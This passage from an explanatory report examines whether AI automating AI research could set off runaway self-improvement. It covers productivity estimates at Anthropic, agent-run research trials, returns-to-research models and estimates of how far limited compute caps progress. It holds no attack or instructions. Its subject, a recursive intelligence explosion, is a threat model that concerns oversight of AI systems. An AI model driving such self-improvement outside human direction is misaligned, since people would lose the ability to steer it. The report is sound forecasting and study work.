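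The extra code may also be worth less per line. Kwa expects AI to speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, which lowers the estimated gain to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If a middle value of 1.83 applies at Anthropic, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the researcher's gain falls to about 2. But if AI also makes the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate of 2.8 rises to 3.2. Kwa's central guess is 2.5. Others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions, and nobody else had checked his mathematics when he published it.

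All of these figures are for researchers' labour. To convert them into research effort, Kwa borrows a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research effort = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With compute unchanged, a 2.83-fold gain in labour multiplies research effort by 1.77, and Kwa's central guess of a 2.5-fold gain multiplies it by about 1.66. Doubling research effort would take a labour gain of about 3.5 times. The exponents depend on how easily labour can replace experiment compute, which is disputed. But the calculation shows how a company can produce eight times as much code without doubling its pace of progress.

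### What agents can and can't take over

So far, this section has treated AI as a help to human researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out whole projects. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model have changed in character. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

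For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded each paper as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They set up and repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for matters such as a scaffolding bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. This surprised the study's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those the human authors started with.

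When those hypotheses ran into difficulty, the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and then stuck with what was left. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer in the setup never recommended accepting the drafts, but the agents added caveats rather than starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

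Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding. The new agent found a realistic dataset, which the first agent had mostly worked without. However, it spent its whole budget in about two days, and its paper had much the same faults as the first agent's.

Two questions are far too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which might have made them harsher. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers also lacked access to Anthropic's strongest model for this kind of work. Still, the failures were severe enough that modest bias among the graders is unlikely to explain them. They are good evidence that mid-2026 agents could do the engineering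 in a project like this but could not direct it.

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, expects this kind of weakness to prevent a fast takeoff. He agrees that AI will become central to building AI, but he thinks the research that can be automated is too narrow, because agents are good at improving a single score while the best researchers get many ideas to work together. In post-training, he says, over 90% of the challenge is gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He also expects more repetition and waste as companies add agents, which would make progress closer to linear than exponential.

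Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. If the comparison is right, a burst of easy gains when agents first arrive is a poor guide to what they will add later, unless better models can also find the harder improvements.

How much this limit matters depends on how much of AI development is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is improving well-defined scores, which agents already do well. If such work makes up most of the effort behind algorithmic progress, an agent with poor judgement could still add a great deal under human direction. The share *f* would then be high, although the decisions left to people would still impose the 1/(1 − *f*) limit.

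### When better AI raises both the share and the supply

A calculation with a fixed *f* describes a single moment. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI models what happens as AI improves. He separates two effects. Better AI can do a larger share of research tasks, which he calls capability. It also supplies more research per unit of inference compute (the compute needed to run AI rather than train it) on the tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency. If a model writes better code with the same inference compute, he counts that as efficiency rather than capability.

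If a laboratory has 100 human researchers and σ is 0, AI that can do half of the tasks can at most double its research, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. If AI can do 99% of the tasks but the laboratory only has enough compute to run the equivalent of 100 researchers, its research also only doubles, because its total workforce is 200. To do ten times as much research, the laboratory needs AI that can do at least 90% of the tasks and enough compute to run the equivalent of 900 researchers.

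For progress to keep accelerating with fixed chips and staff, both effects have to be strong enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli expresses this as two conditions:

- Efficiency returns: λη/β > 1. Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the research that a unit of compute supplies.
- Capability returns: λμ/[(1 − σ)β] > 1. Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the limit set by the tasks that only people can do.

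When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of human-only tasks shrinks by μ%. When research effort rises by 1%, the rate of progress rises by λ%, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Because the smaller of the two returns determines the outcome, very fast gains in capability can't make up for slow gains in efficiency, or the reverse.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), just above the threshold. His central estimate for capability returns is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). When he drew every input at random from its plausible range, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency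 returns were the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, and uncertainty about the growth rate of efficiency contributed more to the uncertainty in the result than all the other inputs combined.

The capability estimate is less secure than the 80% figure suggests. Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the share from time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, and he takes the spread of task lengths from 96 METR test tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. At his rate of one doubling every 131 days, less than 3% of the work that only people could do at the start would be left after about 17 months.

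But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed mainly because of poor judgement, and a longer time horizon on tasks with a clear score may not fix that. If people still have to do some open-ended work however long the time horizon gets, AI capability could become the bottleneck after all.

The model also omits experiment compute, and it represents AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency on tasks that AI can already do. Tadepalli always leaves some share of the work to people, so his model can't describe full automation, which would remove the limit set by human-only tasks.

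## Testing whether the software loop outruns diminishing returns

Progress could slow even after full automation. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but each improvement tends to take more work to find than the last.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers. At first a company can run only one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

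If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling would take three papers and a month and a half, the third would take just over a month, and all the later ones would fit within eight months of the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

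### The growth equation

Most of the literature states this condition with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). For AI software, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, and *R* is research effort. As in Tadepalli's model, λ measures how strongly progress responds to research effort, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A fixed research effort improves efficiency by the same percentage every year if β is 0, but by the same absolute amount if β is 1, so the percentage shrinks.

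Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β).

With human researchers, *R* has to keep growing to make up for the rise in *A*. After full automation, a rise in *A* itself raises *R*. In the simplest case, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on its fixed stock of chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Since the returns to research are *r* = λ/β, growth accelerates if *r* exceeds 1, continues at a steady rate if *r* is exactly 1, and slows if *r* is below 1.

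When λ is 1, this *r* is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy model it is about 0.6 in the fading case and 1.7 in the accelerating one. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.2 that is about 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time. At *r* = 0.8 it is about 1.19, so each takes 19% more. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the times in days are:

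| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 89 | 100 | 119 |
| Third | 79 | 100 | 141 |
| Fifth | 63 | 100 | 200 |
| Tenth | 35 | 100 | 476 |
| First ten together | 628 | 1,000 | 2,461 |

The three cases look similar for the first few doublings, so an outside observer with uncertain measurements of efficiency might need a year or more to tell which one was happening.

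A value of *r* below 1 doesn't rule out fast progress. Eth and Davidson give an example in which *r* is 0.7 and full automation has already cut the first doubling of efficiency to a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in under a year. They think this may be similar to the current yearly improvement in the most advanced systems, including hardware gains. At *r* = 3, the four doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

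λ also matters, even though it cancels out of the threshold. Halving both λ and β leaves *r* the same, but the doubling time then changes less from one doubling to the next. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the last if λ = 0.5, compared with 11% if λ = 1. A lower λ also means a smaller initial jump when a company suddenly gains a large AI workforce.

### Why progress would not become infinite

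At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times in the table shrink so fast that their infinite sum is only 917 days. Taken literally, the equation therefore implies infinitely efficient software after two and a half years. This is an artefact of assuming that *r* never changes and that every improvement immediately adds to research effort.

There must be some limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, and Eth and Davidson point out that *r* would have to fall to zero there, since more research would no longer help. They see no reason to expect this limit to lie just above human ability. Developers will probably train the first AI that can automate all AI research with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain seems to use by adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. Eth and Davidson also argue that if full automation comes early, *r* will have had less time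 to fall, so self-sustaining acceleration is more likely.

The other assumption fails sooner. After 40 doublings, efficiency would be about a trillion times its starting level, and the AI workforce would have less than a day to find, test and put to use the improvements for the next doubling. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the "generation time", the time for one trip round the feedback loop, quickly approaches zero. This requirement makes such growth harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. In the table, the second doubling at *r* = 1.2 already takes slightly less than three months, and Chan and colleagues note that training a frontier model can take that long or longer.

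### Estimating *r* from past research

Nobody can yet measure *r* with an AI workforce, so researchers estimate it from human research. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the equation, this means that λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so

*r* = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

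Eth and Davidson make a rough estimate of this kind for algorithms in general, not just those used in AI. The median class of algorithm became about 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an *r* of 4. They warn against relying heavily on this figure because growth in jobs and degrees is a poor measure of the effort put into improving algorithms.

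The best-known evidence of diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues cite its finding that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a stable rate. This shows that β is above 0, but *r* can still be well above 1. Computer hardware, for example, has needed more and more researchers, yet Davidson estimated in an earlier report that its *r* has historically been about 7, or about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022. These estimates may be somewhat too high, but *r* would probably still be above 1 after a large correction.

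According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes self-sustaining acceleration less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find, but it doesn't show that they are getting harder to find faster than AI could add researchers.

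Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated returns for several kinds of software, and Eth and Davidson use their results:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Linear programming (optimising under linear constraints) | 1.1 |
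| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, which they consider the closest of the five fields to frontier AI. Its estimate ranges from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th, so the true value could be on either side of the threshold. This range assumes that the number of researchers is a good measure of research effort. If the average researcher became more or less productive as the field grew, the uncertainty is larger. According to Eth and Davidson, preliminary internal work at Epoch AI suggested a value at least as high for language models.

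Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of *r* for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, a wide range for forecasting. With λ = 1, efficiency must improve about 130-fold for its growth rate to rise tenfold if *r* is 1.9, but a million-fold if *r* is 1.2. If efficiency gains start at a rate of 3x a year, and we ignore any initial jump from automation, this would take about 1.7 years in the first case and 4.9 years in the second. *r* also has much more opportunity to fall during a million-fold improvement, so a value only slightly above 1 might never produce a large speed-up.

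Eth and Davidson think the software estimates leave out several kinds of progress. Most of the estimates measure gains in training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently finished models run. Gains from scaffolding and from making models think faster multiply the gains from better training algorithms, which might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities might raise it by another factor of two. After these adjustments, which are judgements rather than measurements, their best guess is that *r* is between 1 and 4. The additional gains raise *r* only if the existing count of researchers already includes the people who produced them. Otherwise, the calculation has to include more research effort too.

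### How growing compute distorts the estimates

The biggest weakness of these estimates is that computing power also grew throughout the periods they cover. If researchers made progress partly because they could run more and larger experiments, dividing efficiency growth by growth in the number of researchers overstates how much the added researchers contributed.

Suppose efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles. Counting only researchers as research effort gives an *r* of ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. Suppose instead that researchers and compute contribute equally to research effort, and that compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for the total stock of AI chips. Research effort then grows about 2.6-fold a year, and *r* falls to about 1.2, losing most of its margin above 1 even though the data on software progress are the same.

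Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of this error by counting researchers, experiment compute and the inference compute used for research. They weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. This works if companies spend efficiently, because the share spent on an input then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. If companies misjudge what helps research, the weights will be wrong. The weights are also uncertain because the companies haven't published a full breakdown of their spending.

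Even a correct weighting wouldn't show what happens once compute stops growing. Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in compute may have given researchers new easy ideas to find, because nobody had yet looked for algorithms that work at the new scale. On fixed hardware, researchers would use up these ideas, and returns would diminish faster than they did in the past. More efficient algorithms would partly offset this by letting each experiment use less compute. Taking both effects into account, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for *r* from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. This range is centred on 1 on a logarithmic scale, so it makes self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware a serious possibility but gives little reason to think it more likely than not.

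### What the loop needs before full automation

The condition *r* > 1 depends on research effort rising in proportion to efficiency. While people still do much of the research, a 1% gain in efficiency usually adds less than 1% to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a more general condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

*r* × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1.

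The product of the last two terms is the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. If this product is 1, the condition reduces to *r* > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues take a threefold yearly gain in efficiency and assume that research effort has also grown about threefold a year, which makes *r* equal to 1. They measure capability by the ECI, on which a 1% increase in training compute raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. They assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.

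If *r* is 1, a 1% gain in efficiency must add at least 1% to research effort. The same gain adds 0.065 points to the ECI, so each full point must raise research productivity by about 15% (1% ÷ 0.065). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On these assumptions, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15% more productive.

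Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time didn't clearly show any productivity gain from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The loop would therefore need to be a little under twice as strong to sustain acceleration by itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the shortfall larger.

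The result is sensitive to *r*, because a higher *r* lowers the threshold. If efficiency grows 10x a year rather than 3x, and research effort still triples, *r* is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, and the observed 9% exceeds it. But 10x growth doesn't fit well with the other numbers. With training compute growing 4–5x a year, efficiency growth of 10x implies a gain of about 25 ECI points a year, whereas Claude took more than a year to gain 16. Efficiency growth of 3x implies about 17 points a year, which is closer. This check is rough, since Anthropic's compute may not have followed the industry trend, but it favours the lower *r* as long as capability is measured by the ECI.

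Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the threshold from spending. They infer from earlier work on the trade-off between training and inference compute that one ECI point adds as much AI research labour as 15–30% more inference compute would. They then multiply this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on inference for AI researchers. At the upper end of the range, that share would have to exceed about half for the result to reach the 15% threshold. At the lower end, even a company that spent its whole research budget on inference would fall just short.

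Companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on people and experiments. It may not stay low, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Whether the loop is five to ten times too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a September 2026 guest post on Smith's blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

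The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues comes close to Naam's range under more cautious assumptions about productivity. They apply the engineers' fourfold gain to research effort as a whole, although they note that labour is only one input. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that research effort is proportional to labour^0.55 when compute is fixed, can correct for this. The table applies the rule to a fourfold gain, Kwa's central guess of 2.5-fold, and a twofold gain, all over 16 ECI points.

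| Assumed gain from AI | Gain in research effort | Gain per ECI point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, for all research effort | 4.0x | 9% | 1.8 times |
| Fourfold, for labour only | 2.1x | 5% | 3.2 times |
| 2.5-fold, for labour only | 1.7x | 3% | 4.9 times |
| Twofold, for labour only | 1.5x | 2% | 6.5 times |

A shortfall of around fivefold is therefore plausible for the whole period, and the fourfold survey answer accounts for much of the more optimistic result. All four rows use an *r* of 1. If *r* were 1.5, each shortfall would be a third smaller.

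Naam supports his view with OpenAI's records of how its models perform on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes, and that length was about the same in July 2026 as over the first seven months of the year. By contrast, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80% of the time. Naam acknowledges that the tasks aren't comparable. But if gains on benchmarks carry over only weakly to research, another ECI point will add less research effort than one might expect from benchmarks alone.

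Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Naam points out that Anthropic also reports no cases in which AI completed such work entirely autonomously. Both can be true if AI does much of the work while people still direct it.

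The main reply to Naam is that an average over 16 points hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent return would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Even a gain that applied only to labour would be enough if it had all come during the last 4 points. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

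There is some evidence of such a rise. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity gain are weak evidence, but they also rose, from fourfold in March to twelvefold in October. If that rise applied to all research effort, it would exceed the threshold unless the models gained more than about 7 ECI points in between.

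METR's study of Anthropic offers more direct evidence. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes the study's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Smith's article quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Sceptics reply that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its capabilities. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but experiment compute may also have contributed. Even if AI caused the whole speed-up, the feedback loop could still be too weak to keep accelerating progress by itself.

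A return above 15% might not last either. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably improve some parts of model training much faster than others. As with partly automated research, if two necessary steps each use half of the compute, improving only one of them can at most double the efficiency of the whole process. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If software already uses 50% of a chip's computing capacity, better code can at most double that.

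A METR experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible, gives an early sign of this. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People started more slowly but kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, and newer models might continue to improve for longer. But if AI runs out of improvements sooner than people do, values of *r* estimated from human research are too high for research done by AI.

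## Estimating how far limited compute slows research

A company that automates its research on fixed hardware gets more researchers but no more chips. This could slow its progress a great deal, because AI research is largely experimental. Researchers can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. If a company already has more promising ideas than it can test, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. They could save compute by choosing and designing experiments better, but sceptics expect those savings to run out. If each improvement then takes more experiments to find than the last, progress on the same chips would slow down no matter how many AI researchers the company ran.

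### How companies divide their research compute

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. It started with press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. The reports listed $3 billion for training compute and a $1 billion charge for research compute, whose cost OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes research from training, so Epoch AI added the two and got $5 billion.

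It then estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year together cost roughly $500 million. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The 10% figure is therefore rough, but even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of the total.

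In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found something similar at two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before listing on the stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations done than of the money spent, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between runs or after a failed job. The remaining money pays for experiments, but also for generating training data and training models that the company never releases.

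So companies spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that more thinking can't easily replace them. But the spending shares don't show how much faster research would go with a thousand times as many researchers, because no company has had that many. The 2025 scenario AI 2027 describes a fast takeoff but still assumes that experiments will stay important. Its *Compute Forecast* has the leading company devoting 35% of its compute to experiments and only 5–10% to running the AIs that do the research.

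Companies keep buying chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Forecasters nonetheless assume a fixed stock of chips to estimate how far software improvements alone could advance AI.

### How a fixed supply of compute caps research

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a "constant elasticity of substitution" function. For AI research it is

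*R* = [α*L*^ρ + (1 − α)*E*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here *R* is research effort, *L* is the labour of human and AI researchers, and *E* is experiment compute. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much labour contributes at the starting point. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If *L* and *E* both equal 1 today, *R* is also 1. Suppose *L* then grows while *E* stays the same. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero, so *R* can never exceed (1 − α)^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, this cap is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even unlimited labour would raise research effort only 32-fold. If ρ is 0, the function becomes *L*^α × *E*^(1 − α), which keeps growing as *L* grows. If ρ is positive, *L*^ρ grows without limit, and so does *R*. *R* is therefore capped only if ρ is negative, which means σ is below 1.

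The table gives research effort, as a multiple of today's, for different increases in labour with compute fixed and α = 0.5.

| ρ | σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No cap |
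| 0.5 | 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | No cap |

Doubling the number of researchers has nearly the same effect in every row, so a small error in ρ would be hard to notice at a company today. The same error could change a forecast for a million AI researchers by a factor of a hundred.

The caps come from Tom Davidson's rough research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They are very sensitive to α, which Davidson sets to 0.5 throughout and considers less important than ρ. If companies spend efficiently, α equals labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate from OpenAI's 2024 budget that compute accounts for about two-thirds of that spending, which leaves one-third for labour. With α = 1/3, the cap for ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 7.6, and the cap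 for ρ = −0.1 falls from 1,024 to about 58.

### Acceleration can stop well before the cap

Each extra researcher adds less as research effort approaches the cap. With ρ = −0.2 and α = 0.5, a 1% increase in labour initially raises research effort by 0.5%, but by only 0.2% once labour has grown a thousandfold. If better algorithms help only by supplying more AI labour, progress keeps accelerating only while the returns to research, *r*, multiplied by this percentage exceed 1. So *r* would have to be above 2 at the start and above 5 by the time labour had grown a thousandfold. Progress could therefore stop accelerating before it reached the cap of 32 times its initial speed.

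In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out the conditions under which progress would keep accelerating indefinitely on fixed hardware. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
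| σ above 1 | *r* above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | *r* × labour's share above 1 |
| σ below 1 | New ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, since it would let human researchers alone produce an intelligence explosion. If σ is below 1, AI could still cause a burst of progress, but the burst would fade as compute became the limit.

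Even when there is no cap, the middle condition is hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from OpenAI's growth after November 2022. Each year, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. Weighting compute at two-thirds gives an *r* of just under 1. With a fixed stock of chips and σ = 1, better AI increases only the labour input, which has a one-third weight, so the relevant figure is about 0.3. Their other central estimates, based on counts of published papers, all exceed 1, but the same correction brings them below 1 too. On these numbers, progress on fixed hardware would speed up when the AI researchers arrived and then slow down again.

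Ho and Whitfill think their data may understate *r*, because the company's researchers also used ideas from academics, whose numbers and compute probably grew more slowly. Counting them would lower the estimated growth in research effort and so raise *r*. But *r* would have to be about 3 to reach the threshold.

### What four AI companies' hiring and spending imply

Until 2025, most estimates of σ applied to this question came from other industries. Davidson quotes an Epoch AI article that relied on a 2014 study of American manufacturing by the economists Oberfield and Raval. They estimated that σ between labour and capital was about 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. With equal weights, that caps research at a little under six times its present pace. Davidson understands that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between about 2 and about 100 times the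 present pace.

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate for AI research itself. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other will shift strongly towards compute, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions won't. Whitfill and Wu assume that companies keep their costs as low as possible, which gives

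ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant.

The slope of this line is σ. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That would make compute and researchers strong substitutes, so limited compute would not cap the speed of research.

In another version, they replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run, because researchers may need larger experiments as frontier models grow. That number is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra frontier-sized experiments.

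The same history can give both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and a company goes from one unit of research compute per researcher to eight. That is an eightfold rise in response to a twofold change in relative prices, and since 2³ = 8, σ is 3. Now suppose the company's frontier training runs also need eight times as much compute as before. Each frontier-sized experiment then costs four times as much, but the company still pays for the same number per researcher. It hasn't replaced any of them with labour, even though labour has become cheaper relative to experiments, so σ is 0.

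Which version is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Whitfill and Wu note that if the first version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed enormously. The first version does have better data, though.

Neither set of data is good. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption. The second version holds training compute fixed, so research compute can't vary either, and the estimate depends entirely on how headcount moved with prices. Epoch AI's estimate also suggests that most of what OpenAI called training wasn't final training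 runs, in which case the true ratio is very different. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the estimate of σ doesn't change, but if the true ratio changed over time, the estimate could be badly distorted.

The other figures involve guesswork too. The headcounts include operations staff as well as researchers. Whitfill and Wu took average pay from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled in the rest from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company used.

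They repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. This is true of the second version, where σ stayed close to zero or below it, but the first version is less stable. Its estimate falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when only data from 2020 onwards is used, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Although 0.89 is close to 1, any σ below 1 implies a cap.

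Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. The study shows that forecasters most need to find out how large an experiment must be before its result holds for a frontier model, but it doesn't give them a usable value of σ.

### Whether factories are a good guide

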